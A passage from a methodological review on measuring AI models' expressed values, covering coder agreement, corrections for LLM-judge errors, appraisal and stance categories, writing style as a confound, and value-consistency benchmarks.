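Zeng and colleagues show how much testing and refining a coding manual can improve agreement between coders. They asked two students, who had no experience of coding evaluation, to label news reports about COVID-19. In the pilot, the students marked 810 evaluations between them but only 341 in common. One had treated neutral verbs such as "reported" as evaluations, so the researchers added a rule against this. By the fourth round, kappa for the subtypes of attitude had risen from 0.360 to 0.794. The same two people coded in every round, so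 some of the gain may come from practice and shared habits. A stricter test would be to give the finished manual to two new coders.

Fuoli acknowledges that the method is slow and may work less well for invoked attitude. There is also no agreed minimum for reliability, so a manual could be made as reliable as possible and still not be reliable enough. Other appraisal researchers prefer to allow several readings of a text. That is reasonable for interpreting a single speech, but a score requires coders to settle on labels.

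If the coder is a language model, the manual becomes its prompt. Researchers should measure its final error rates on texts they did not use to refine the prompt, or the measured rates will probably be too low.

### From records to scores

A researcher can calculate three scores for each value from the records:

- **Mention rate** = M / N
- **Endorsement rate** = E / N
- **Net endorsement** = (E − R) / N

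N is the number of units (sentences, answers or conversations), M is the number that mention the value, E is the number in which the assistant endorses it, and R is the number in which the assistant rejects it. Net endorsement runs from −1 to +1. A score of zero can mean that the assistant never takes a position on the value, or that it endorses and rejects the value equally often, so researchers should also report E and R.

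The choice of unit can change the scores a lot. Suppose a conversation contains four answers, each six sentences long. One is the fireworks answer, and the other three are about hiring a stage and mention neither value.

| Unit | Mention rate, either value | Endorsement rate, tradition | Endorsement rate, animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentence** | 3 of 24 = 12.5% | 0% | 1 of 24 = 4.2% |
| **Answer** | 1 of 4 = 25% | 0% | 1 of 4 = 25% |
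| **Conversation** | 1 of 1 = 100% | 0% | 1 of 1 = 100% |

When the unit is the sentence, an assistant that adds more background information gets a lower endorsement rate, even if its opinions are the same. When the unit is the conversation, the rate tends to rise with length, because longer conversations give the assistant more chances to endorse something. Answers are a sensible middle choice of unit for comparing assistants, provided they respond to the same requests. Percentages from studies that use different units are not comparable.

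Researchers who combine sentences into larger units also need a rule for merging labels. When *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* merges the steps of a model's reasoning, it takes the most common position on each value and breaks ties in favour of the latest one. If only inscribed attitudes count, this rule would give 0 for the three fireworks sentences about animal welfare, because two of them have position 0, and the assistant's only endorsement would be lost. Researchers could avoid this by counting an answer as an endorsement if any of its sentences endorses the value, but then a single mistaken label would be enough to create an endorsement.

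A score also depends on which sentences its denominator includes. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) measures how far models shift from reporting views to giving their own when a user asks them to. Two model judges sorted sentences into reports and facts, the speaker's own stance, and filler. The score divides the number of own-stance sentences by the total of own-stance sentences and reports, which leaves out filler. It resembles an endorsement rate for all values at once.

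On one question, a model scored 0.375 when asked for its "take" and 0.600 when a user claimed that the answer was clear-cut and invited the model to disagree. An endorsement rate therefore partly reflects how users phrase their requests. Liu and Ren also treat a sentence as filler if their judges disagree about it, and exclude it from the calculation. This rule is simple, but it means the score describes only the sentences that were easy to label.

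### How coder errors distort a rate

Suppose an assistant endorses tradition in 100 of 1,000 answers, a true rate of 10%. A model judge detects 95% of these endorsements but also mislabels 20% of the other answers as endorsements. These rates are close to GPT-4's in the test on counterspeech. The judge reports 95 real endorsements and 180 false ones, so the observed rate is 27.5% and almost two-thirds of the reported endorsements are wrong.

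In general:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

False alarms matter so much here because answers without an endorsement outnumber those with one nine to one. Detecting every endorsement would change the observed rate only from 27.5% to 28%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 5% would lower it to 14%. When endorsements are rare, teaching a judge to recognise mentions is therefore much more useful than making it more sensitive.

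The errors can also make assistants look more alike than they are. If a second assistant endorsed tradition in 20% of its answers, twice as often as the first, the same judge would report 35% for the second assistant and 27.5% for the first.

### Correcting the rate

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the equation to recover the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

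In the example, the formula gives (0.275 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. It corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which of the 275 labels are wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), applies the formula to model judges. Researchers estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have also coded, and treat the human labels as correct. This is a strong assumption for values, since people often disagree about them. The judge must also do better than chance, which means its detection rate must exceed its false-alarm rate (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

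Another assumption is that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the human-coded sample as in the texts being scored. This assumption could easily fail in a value study. A judge is unlikely to code an answer as endorsing tradition if the answer never mentions tradition, so its false-alarm rate will probably be higher for an assistant that often reports other people's views about tradition.

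Suppose two assistants each endorse tradition in 10% of their answers, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 20% for the first and 30% for the second. The judge labels 36.5% of the second assistant's answers as endorsing tradition. If researchers correct that figure with the judge's error rates for the first assistant, they get 22%, more than double the true rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem when model judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler used shared error rates, one comparison identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates on each model separately before using shared rates.

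The correction also fails if the human-coded sample is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Combining model labels with a human-coded sample

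Newer methods use the human-coded sample to correct the final rate directly, without estimating the two error rates. The best known is prediction-powered inference. Suppose people code a random sample of 200 answers and label 20 as endorsements, while the model judge labels 55 of the same answers that way. The judge's rate on this sample is 17.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from its rate of 27.5% on the full collection gives a corrected rate of 10%.

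A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's rates on the full collection and on the human-coded sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge's labels are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best adjustment is as precise as possible for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions.

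Their formulas give these approximate 95% margins of error for a true rate of 10%, with 200 human-coded answers and a very large number of model-coded ones.

| Method | Judge with 20% false alarms | Judge with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels alone** | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| **Rogan–Gladen correction** | ±7.1 points | ±3.4 points |
| **Prediction-powered inference** | ±5.4 points | ±3.0 points |
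| **PPI++** | ±3.6 points | ±2.6 points |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real data. They tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected labels from any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge could give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

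Prediction-powered inference and PPI++ need a human-coded sample representative of the full collection. Adding extra endorsements to the sample because they are rare would bias both methods. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such a sample if the judge's error rates stay the same, which is Lee and colleagues' main reason for preferring it. For estimating a single rate, a random sample with PPI++ seems the better choice.

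Whichever method researchers use, the people coding the sample should not see the judge's labels first, because this may make the judge look more accurate than it is. The coders in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* did see the labels first.

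## How well human and model coders agree

Corrections for a model judge's errors are only as reliable as the human labels they use. Researchers borrow categories from linguistics partly because they hope coders will agree more often. So far, coders have usually agreed poorly when sorting evaluations into affect, judgement and appreciation. They have agreed much better about whether a piece of advice supports a value, but the stance labels may not be the reason.

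### Students, an expert and three models

Imamovic and colleagues compared people and models on the same appraisal categories. They used 22 TED talks, two from each of eleven fields such as business and history. The human coders were 24 linguistics students who learned appraisal theory and practised coding in a one-semester course. Two students coded each talk, deciding whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed affect, judgement or appreciation. They could choose several categories or mark a sentence as ambiguous.

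An experienced researcher then coded 20 sentences from each talk, 440 in all. These labels were the standard for evaluating three open models: Qwen3-30B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. The table gives the average Krippendorff's alpha.

| Coders compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two students** | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| **Two students and the expert** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
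| **Qwen and the expert** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| **Llama and the expert** | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| **Mistral and the expert** | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Every figure is far below 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. With labels this unreliable, a researcher could easily mistake a difference between two coders for a difference between two assistants.

The models agreed with the expert more than the newly trained students did on all three classes of attitude. The comparison is slightly uneven because the students' row also includes their disagreements with each other. Leaving those out would probably change little, since the students agreed with each other about as poorly as the whole group did. A bigger limitation is that there was only one expert. Another might have labelled many sentences differently, so matching this expert's labels is a lower standard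 than coding the sentences correctly.

The researchers tried three prompts on Qwen and chose the one that scored highest, with an F1 score of 0.49. A prompt with full definitions of the three classes scored 0.43, and one with brief definitions scored 0.24. The researchers describe the chosen prompt as following the theory closely, but the version they print names the classes without defining them and calls appreciation "appraisal". The classes were unevenly represented in the test sentences, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.49 may mean little. Still, the test gives no evidence that explaining the theory to a model improves its labels.

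Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a task, helped Qwen with the simpler task of recognising evaluative sentences but not with sorting them into the three classes. After the researchers trained it on 60% of the expert's labels, its F1 for recognising evaluative sentences rose from 0.69 to 0.77. Its average F1 for the three classes fell from 0.52 to 0.30, and its F1 for affect alone fell from 0.74 to 0.17. Part of the fall occurred because the fine-tuned model could give a sentence several classes, while the earlier scores assumed one class each. The training set was also very small, at a few hundred sentences.

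The study can't show whether appraisal theory helped the students, because no group coded the talks without learning it first. The researchers also left out engagement, which they considered too complex. Engagement is the part of the theory that separates adopting a view from reporting it, so the low scores are not direct evidence about how well coders recognise endorsement.

### What the students disagreed about

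Some disagreements were slips. One student marked "we got really badly lost" as not evaluative, despite the word "badly". The researchers suggest the cause was tiredness or a difference in native language. None of the students were native English speakers, and pairs had no time in class to discuss their disagreements and code again.

Coding whole sentences caused other disagreements. In one sentence, a speaker says "the biologists get furious with me" and explains that there is "absolutely no evidence" yet of life beyond Earth. One student labelled the sentence as affect, and the other labelled it as judgement and appreciation. The researchers think each student coded a different half of the sentence. If so, they didn't disagree about any particular phrase, but the sentence still counts as a disagreement in the agreement score.

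The same sentence shows how confusing it was to decide whose feelings to code. The instructions asked only for the speaker's feelings, so the researchers rejected the label "affect" for a sentence about people who disliked some music. But they say one student missed the affect in "furious", although it was the biologists who were angry. If the scheme had included a field for whose feeling it was, both students could have recorded the anger and attributed it to the biologists. This is the study's best evidence that stance categories could raise agreement, but it is anecdotal because the researchers do not count how many disagreements each cause explains.

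### Whether marked phrases and more training help

Imamovic and colleagues recommend that coders mark the exact words behind each label. Jonathon Read and John Carroll had already tried this in a 2012 study. Two annotators who knew the theory well marked phrases of any length in 38 newspaper book reviews and assigned each phrase one of 32 categories from attitude, engagement and graduation. Read and Carroll counted overlapping phrases as matches and treated each annotator in turn as the standard for the other.

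| Decision | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| **Which phrases express appraisal** | 0.70 |
| **Attitude, engagement or graduation** | 0.64 |
| **Affect** | 0.52 |
| **Judgement** | 0.59 |
| **Appreciation** | 0.57 |

These F1 scores aren't comparable with the students' alphas, even though they are higher, because F1 doesn't correct for chance. Most disagreements were about whether a phrase expressed appraisal at all, rather than about its category. For example, the annotators often differed on which wording to mark as engagement (F1 = 0.51), but when they marked the same wording, they agreed well about its type, even for the most detailed categories.

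Engagement may be easier to classify than to find. A value study could therefore have one person mark the evaluations first and then ask several coders who endorses each one.

Read and Carroll's annotators also met halfway through the annotation to discuss their most common disagreements, but their agreement changed only slightly. Agreement rose much more in Zeng and colleagues' study of editorials about the war in Ukraine. Six master's students studied the theory, attended a tutorial and coded a trial editorial, on which agreement was only 0.267. After a second training session and a revision of the guidelines, they coded another editorial and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.812.

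The gain is large, and the later study of COVID-19 reports found a similar one. But each of the two agreement figures for the editorials comes from a single text of under 600 words, and the second text may have been easier to code. The researchers don't report agreement for the rest of the 120 editorials, which the students coded after the trials.

Some of the new rules also raise agreement by making coders choose the same label in ambiguous cases, whatever the writer meant. For example, when a phrase could assess either how normal or how ethical someone's behaviour is, the students must choose ethics. If a value study told coders to choose tradition whenever they hesitated between tradition and conformity, its kappa would rise, but it would overstate how often the assistant expresses tradition.

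Shared habits, like shared rules, can lead coders to choose the same label even when they interpret the text differently. The students, for example, tended to label an appreciation as "valuation" when it did not clearly fit either of the other two subtypes.

Read and Carroll also ran a survey that comes close to testing whether knowing appraisal theory helps people agree. They asked 47 people to classify 30 sentences containing a form of the word "abandon". The options included an emotion, a judgement of someone's reliability and a judgement of someone's morality. Fleiss' kappa for the whole group was only 0.135. Native English speakers who knew the theory agreed most, at 0.178, while non-native speakers who knew it agreed least.

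The low scores are unsurprising because Read and Carroll chose "abandon" after their own annotators had disagreed about it. The differences between the groups suggest that a good command of English mattered more than knowing the theory, so a lesson in appraisal theory probably won't be enough to fix low scores on difficult words.

### Agreement about kinds of stance

Simaki, Paradis and colleagues tested categories of stance instead of attitude in *Annotating Speaker Stance in Discourse*. They built the Brexit Blog Corpus from political blogs about the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union. Two annotators independently coded the texts using ten categories, including certainty, necessity, source of knowledge, and agreement or disagreement. The researchers considered the agreement between the annotators satisfactory.

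*Evaluating stance annotation of Twitter data* applied six of these categories to tweets and found relatively low agreement. It discusses the nature of the data, the difficulty of the task and the type of categories as possible reasons. Agreement on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another, so a researcher who codes an assistant's advice needs to measure agreement on that advice, even if the scheme worked well on blogs.

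Neither scheme identifies values. A coder could label "The bakery must keep its traditions" as expressing necessity without recording what is necessary or why. Kiesling and colleagues applied three scales to Reddit discussions: affect, investment and alignment. These scales are closer to Du Bois's stance triangle, but they don't identify values either.

### Finding a value, then labelling the stance

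*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* provides the strongest case for combining value labels with stance labels. In its scheme, part of a framework called VALDI, the coder first decides which of Schwartz's ten values are present in a piece of advice, then labels each of those values as endorsed, discouraged or discussed neutrally.

The instructions require the model judge to count a value as present only if removing it would change the recommendation, and to base the stance label only on what the text finally recommends. Suppose an assistant tells the heir to the bakery, "Keep baking by hand, because your family always has." The judge should label tradition as endorsed. If the assistant instead says, "You could honour the family custom or buy the ovens, and both have their merits," tradition is at most discussed neutrally.

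Two people independently coded 240 texts written by GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for the full set of labels, which includes "absent". For detecting values, it is given as 0.75 in the main text and 0.81 in an appendix. Either figure would be good for a task this subjective. The model judge used GPT-4.1 mini to detect values and GPT-4.1 to label the stance, and its agreement with human labels was about 0.62.

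These figures are much higher than those for appraisal, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. VALDI's coders answered questions about ten named values, so they did not have to find evaluative phrases or classify the wording. The texts were probably also easier to code, because GPT-4o was given definitions of the ten values before it wrote its advice and was instructed to be decisive and avoid neutrality. This should make both the value and the stance clearer than they are in ordinary conversation.

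The kappa for the full set of labels is also a poor measure of how well the coders distinguished endorsement from neutral discussion. Suppose two coders consider ten values in each of 100 texts, which gives 1,000 decisions. For simplicity, assume they never label a value as discouraged.

| | B: absent | B: endorsed | B: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: absent** | 780 | 10 | 10 | 800 |
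| **A: endorsed** | 10 | 63 | 27 | 100 |
| **A: neutral** | 10 | 27 | 63 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The coders agree on 906 of the 1,000 decisions. Chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so kappa is (0.906 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.72. In the 180 cases where both coders found the value, they agree about the stance in 126, or 70%. Chance agreement for these cases is 50%, so kappa is only 0.40. The overall kappa is higher mostly because the coders agree about which values are absent.

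VALDI's coders may have agreed much more closely than this on stance. A separate kappa for the values that both coders detected would show whether they did, but the study reports stance agreement only for the full set of labels. Any value study that uses stance labels should report both figures.

The study's main scores compare a model's statements about which values it would encourage with the values its advice encourages, and they merge "discussed neutrally" with "absent". This is reasonable for measuring whether advice promotes a value, since neither label counts as promoting it. But the scores can't distinguish advice that weighs tradition carefully without taking a side from advice that never mentions it.

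On these scores, GPT-4o's advice often failed to match its stated values. The match was 0.45, where 1 is perfect and random labels would score about 0.30. It fell to 0.42 when the model reasoned before giving advice. Two of the three other models also matched less well after reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash matched slightly better. Some of the mismatch must come from the judge, because its errors would lower the score even for a perfectly consistent model.

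### Mistakes that model coders repeat

A single agreement figure doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a model coder makes. Imamović, Deilen and colleagues (2024) examined these mistakes in *Using ChatGPT for Annotation of Attitude within the Appraisal Theory*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the transcripts of 11 TED talks and asked it to list the evaluative words and classify each one. One trained linguist checked the results.

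The linguist rejected only 21 of the 381 items the model listed as evaluative, a precision of 94.5%. But in the five talks that the linguist searched completely, the model found only 177 of the 662 evaluative items (27%). It tended to list about 30 items per talk, regardless of the talk's length. When the researchers split the talks into three parts, it listed many more items but still missed many.

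This pattern would distort a value score. If a judge stops after about the same number of items in every answer, it will miss more in long answers, so an assistant that writes long answers will seem to express values less often per sentence. Researchers can check for this by coding the same answers whole and in parts, then comparing the results.

The model's results also changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. It listed 46 items in the medical talk the first time and 75 the second. They used the ordinary chat interface, which introduces some randomness, so part of this variation was avoidable. The model also listed at least 15 words that did not occur in the talks. One was "unequal", which it apparently inferred from a passage about "wealth disparity". The inference is sensible, but a coder recording wording has to use the speaker's own words.

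For the items the linguist accepted, kappa was 0.52 for the three main classes of attitude and 0.34 for the most detailed categories. The model chose affect 160 times and the linguist only 95 times. For example, the model labelled "caring" in "a caring doctor" as a feeling of trust, while the linguist labelled it as moral praise. The three models tested by Imamovic and colleagues also often labelled the other two classes as affect. They agreed with the expert on 84% to 90% of the sentences the expert had labelled as affect, but on only 16% to 22% of those labelled as judgement.

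Some of this bias may come from the prompt, since the version printed in the later study did not define judgement. The error matters for measuring values because a judge that records only trust in "a caring doctor" can miss that the speaker is praising care for others, which is close to benevolence on Schwartz's list.

Model coders also lack context that human readers have. Sikorskii and Carrio-Pastor (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Interpretation of Appraisals in Spanish Digital Discourse*, had GPT-4 code 200 social media posts about the 2024 floods in Valencia. The model coded each post once on its own and once with background information from a database of relevant people, events and cultural norms. The background information raised its accuracy against one expert's labels from 67.3% to 84.7%.

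One post consisted of the word "VERDE". GPT-4 first interpreted it as the Spanish word for "green" and found no evaluation. With the background information, it identified the word as an acronym for "Viva El Rey De España" ("Long live the King of Spain"). In another post, the writer asked whether people believed the Queen's pain. GPT-4 first labelled this as affect, but with the background information it labelled it as a judgement of her sincerity.

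Both conditions used the same appraisal categories, so the improvement came from background knowledge, not the theory. The researchers built the database around this crisis, and a general database would probably help less. The most useful context for coding an assistant's answers is easier to provide, because it is usually the user's message and the earlier conversation.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are now very old, and the models in the 2026 appraisal study are much weaker than the best current ones. Current models probably miss fewer evaluations and invent fewer words. Researchers still need to test for systematic biases, because a more capable model could apply a mistaken interpretation more consistently.

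Another risk is using a judge from the same family as the model it codes. Contreras's results hinted that models may share habits that make them agree with one another more than with people, and models with similar training may share more of these habits.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* used OpenAI models as the judge to code text by GPT-4o. It compared the judge's codes with people's only on text by OpenAI models, then also used the judge on text by Gemini, Llama and Qwen. If the judge is more accurate on text from one model family, some of the differences between the models' scores come from the judge's errors. Researchers could check this by having people code a sample from every model and by repeating the analysis with a judge from another developer. If the ranking of the models changes with the judge, they should not report it as a finding about the models.

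### When both coders may be right

Some researchers argue that disagreement is not always an error. Imamovic and colleagues think several labels can be plausible for the same sentence, and they recommend methods that preserve different readings. *Evaluating stance annotation of Twitter data* also questions whether agreement scores are a reliable measure of quality for categories based on meaning.

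In an example from Read and Carroll, a book review mentions a character who learns to forgive a man for "abandoning" her. One annotator read the word as expressing her distress, and the other read it as criticism of the man. After discussing the case, each understood the other's reading, and neither had a reason to give up their own. A rule could force them to choose the same label, but the sentence would still be ambiguous.

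Researchers can keep this information by recording how many coders chose each label. If six out of ten coders think an answer endorses tradition, the answer can count as 0.6 of an endorsement. The average over many answers estimates how often a coder would see an endorsement. This method suits studies of what readers take from an assistant's text, provided the coders resemble those readers. Epstein and colleagues went further in their study of social media posts and predicted each person's labels separately.

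Researchers may excuse poor coding as a difference of opinion. The student who overlooked "badly", for example, made a mistake. The rise in agreement from 0.267 to 0.812 in the study of editorials also suggests that unclear instructions can cause much disagreement. To distinguish poor coding from real differences in interpretation, researchers could show coders each other's labels and reasons after they have finished. A label that a coder then withdraws was probably a mistake, but if both coders understand the other's reading and keep their own, the text is probably ambiguous.

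Coders are also more likely to have legitimate disagreements about the value behind an evaluation than about whose evaluation it is. FactBank's annotators agreed almost perfectly about sources. In "Your accountant thinks the loan is reckless", the evaluation is plainly the accountant's, but the value behind it is much less clear. Researchers can therefore reasonably require high agreement about source and voice, while accepting and reporting a range of answers about the value.

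### A direct test of stance categories

The best test of whether stance categories raise agreement would be to have people code the same texts with and without them. The main studies of appraisal and VALDI each gave all their human coders the same categories, so they can't answer this question. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.58 without stance labels in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* and 0.81 with them in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. But the first group had to pick the single most prominent value in each text, while the second could pick several, so the difference may be unrelated to the stance labels.

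A fair experiment could use 400 answers from several assistants. Some would give direct advice, and others would report people's opinions, discuss a value conditionally or contain text written for the user. The researchers would randomly assign coders to one of two groups:

- **Values only:** coders read the conversation and decide whether the assistant endorses, rejects or does neither to each value on a list.
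- **Values and stance:** coders first record the source, the voice and how the writer treats the claim, then make the same final decision.

Both groups need the same list of values and the same amount of training, because extra practice alone could raise agreement. The researchers should calculate kappa only for the final decision, since the second group has more labels to disagree about. They could then repeat the experiment with model judges by giving each judge both sets of instructions.

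If the theory helps as its supporters expect, the second group should agree more about reported opinions and requested text, where coders who rely on intuition may follow different rules. The two groups should differ little on direct advice such as "I would keep the traditions." The extra steps could also lower agreement, because coders may get tired or misidentify the source and so choose the wrong final label.

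The closest evidence comes from Gligorić and colleagues, who had GPT-4 label the same texts with and without an explanation of the distinction between use and mention. This is the right design, but the study measured how accurately the model recognised harmful posts, not whether several coders agree about values.

The experiment should also include passages written so that the correct answer is known in advance, because coders can agree on a wrong answer. In CFProbe, the human coders and the judge may have agreed partly because both attributed the values of a model's assigned role to the model itself. If stance categories helped coders avoid that mistake, accuracy would improve even if agreement stayed the same.

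## Whether the score measures values

A score can measure something other than values even when two coders agree on every label. Suppose one assistant tends to write "I would keep the traditions" and another tends to write "Many owners keep the traditions." The coders label both correctly, and the first assistant gets a higher endorsement rate for tradition. But the two assistants might make the same choice if a user insisted on one, in which case their scores would differ only because of how they write.

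### From a loose concept to a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) recommends a framework from the social sciences that divides measurement into four levels: a loose concept that different people understand differently, an explicit definition of it, an instrument that applies the definition, and the scores obtained with the instrument. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to say what the scores mean.

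| Level | In a study of an assistant's values |
|---|---|
| **Loose concept** | "the values the assistant expresses" |
| **Defined concept** | endorsement, in the assistant's own voice, of a standard for judging options |
| **Instrument** | the coding manual or the model judge's prompt |
| **Score** | the endorsement rate for each value |

Stance theory belongs at the second level. It provides the distinctions researchers need for a definition, such as the one between endorsing a value and reporting someone else's. Researchers can't use it to determine whether a particular judge, which is the measuring instrument, applies those distinctions correctly.

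Separating the levels helps researchers see what they disagree about. The two prompts in *Values in the Wild* that gave such different figures for helpfulness used different definitions, so the difference doesn't show that either figure is wrong. But if a judge attributes the father's opinion about the bakery to the assistant, the fault may be in the instrument rather than the definition.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms Using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi et al., 2025) uses a theory of language to define a different concept, representational harms, which come from the way a text portrays a social group. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting or insulting, from the effect on other people. Corvi and colleagues use this distinction to define the harms as effects and classify the acts in a system's output that cause them. From this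 they develop new definitions of stereotyping, demeaning and erasure.

Distinguishing an act from its effect is useful because a coder can find the act in a text but needs evidence about readers to establish its effect. Similarly, a coder in a value study can find an endorsement in a text but needs other evidence to establish what caused it. Corvi and colleagues' work is theoretical, so it shows how a theory of language can make a definition more precise, but not that the resulting scores are better.

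### Writing style as a rival explanation

The main alternative explanation for a low endorsement rate is register, the style of language people use in a particular situation, such as the impersonal style of an encyclopedia. If developers train an assistant to hedge or stay neutral on disputed questions, it will seldom endorse a value, whatever values guide its choices.

| | Frank assistant | Reserved assistant |
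|---|---|---|
| **Endorses tradition** | 40 | 8 |
| **Rejects tradition** | 10 | 2 |
| **Takes no position** | 50 | 90 |
| **Endorsement rate** | 40% | 8% |
| **Endorsements as a share of positions taken** | 80% | 80% |

Both assistants favour tradition in 80% of the answers where they take a position. The frank assistant's endorsement rate is five times as high because it takes a position more often, which doesn't show that it is more attached to tradition. Researchers can report the share of positions that favour tradition, E / (E + R), next to the endorsement rate to separate how often an assistant takes sides from which side it takes. But the reserved assistant's share comes from only ten answers, and that assistant may take a position only when the case for tradition is unusually strong.

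Model prose has a distinctive register compared with human writing. *Does ChatGPT Write Like a Student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) counted engagement markers, Hyland's term for the ways a writer addresses readers, in 145 argumentative essays by ChatGPT and 145 by students. The students used significantly more of them and a wider variety, and ChatGPT used especially few questions and personal asides. ChatGPT's essays were therefore less conversational, but they may have endorsed just as much, because a writer can endorse something without addressing the reader, as in "Tradition deserves protection."

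Herbold and colleagues (2023) came closer to counting stance in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*. They found that ChatGPT used fewer epistemic markers, such as "I think", than the student writers did. This suggests an impersonal style more than a hedging one, and an impersonal writer can still endorse values through bare assertions.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart et al., 2025) found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, were closer to human writers in grammar and rhetoric than models further trained to follow instructions were. This fits the idea that assistants acquire their register in that further training. All these studies used models that are now old, and register may have changed since.

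Training doesn't always lower value scores. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora and colleagues counted the different values that a judge found in several models' output before they tried to change those values. The instruction-trained models expressed the widest range and the base models the narrowest. The judge's prompt had no rule against counting values that a text merely mentions, so an assistant that surveys many considerations would score highly even if it endorsed none of them. A cautious register can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how the instrument treats values that are only mentioned.

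Researchers could test the effect of register by rewriting the same recommendations in frank, hedged and impersonal styles. If the scores changed while the recommended options stayed the same, the scores would partly measure style.

### Whether scores stay stable

Values apply across situations, so a score that changes with every small change of context would be a poor measure of them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang and colleagues placed each of 242 survey items in 625 contexts. Each context described a person's situation, and together they covered every combination of five levels of four factors: economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The models answered on a rating scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into scores for Schwartz's ten values.

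The contexts affected power, stimulation and hedonism most, and barely affected universalism and benevolence. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. When the models reasoned before answering, their overall sensitivity to context fell by about 12%, but their sensitivity to risk rose by 13%.

These results suggest that a score for benevolence is more likely to hold in a new situation than a score for power. But the contexts described a persona, so some of the changes may come from role-play. A model that rates security as more important when it speaks for someone in a dangerous town might be describing that person accurately. One could separate the two explanations by giving the models the same facts about the town without asking them to answer as a resident.

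The study also provides little evidence about stance in free text, because the models chose ratings and no judge had to distinguish endorsing a value from mentioning it. The study still required interpretation, since five language models decided which values each survey item reflected.

Stable answers can also be wrong. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o five times to predict which emoji belonged with a tweet. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency exceeded accuracy by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. If a judge repeatedly made the same mistake about an assistant's values, its answers would likewise seem more certain than they should.

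*VAL-Bench* tests stability in free text. It contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts, which a language model generated from disputes described on Wikipedia. One prompt in a pair might ask the tested model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other to explain why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A model judge rates how far the two answers agree, from −2 to +2, and the average is converted to a score from 0 to 100. A pair counts as fully consistent if the tested model refuses both prompts, and gets half marks if it refuses one.

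The Claude models scored far above the GPT models and also refused more often. *VAL-Bench* attributes much of the variation between models to refusals. Its scoring rules make it possible to check this by removing every pair that contains a refusal and recalculating the average.

| Model | Consistency score | Refused one side | Refused both sides | Score without refusals (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
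| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 69 | 30.4% | 15.1% | 71 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 68 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 69 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 43 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 43 |
| **GPT-4o** | 25 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 25 |
| **GPT-5 Chat** | 19 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19 |

The scores hardly change, so refusals explain very little of the gap. Register could still explain some of it, because the benchmark deliberately counts neutral answers as consistent. A model that responds to both prompts with the same balanced overview of sweatshops can get full marks without endorsing anything. To find out how often this happens, a coder would have to label the stance of each answer as well as whether the two answers agree.

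A low score could also reflect either inconsistent values or a willingness to write what the user asks for, and the benchmark provides no way to tell which. The prompts resemble interview questions for people who already hold the view, so a model might treat "Explain why you believe that sweatshops are necessary" as a request to speak for such a person.

The judge was good at recognising clear disagreement but less good at recognising agreement. On pairs designed to conflict, it gave an average score of 8, compared with 3 from human annotators. On pairs designed to agree, it gave 82 and the annotators gave 99. When a model paraphrased the answers to make them shorter and more readable, both of the judge's averages rose by less than four points. This suggests that minor changes of style have little effect on the scores, but the test did not specifically add or remove hedges.

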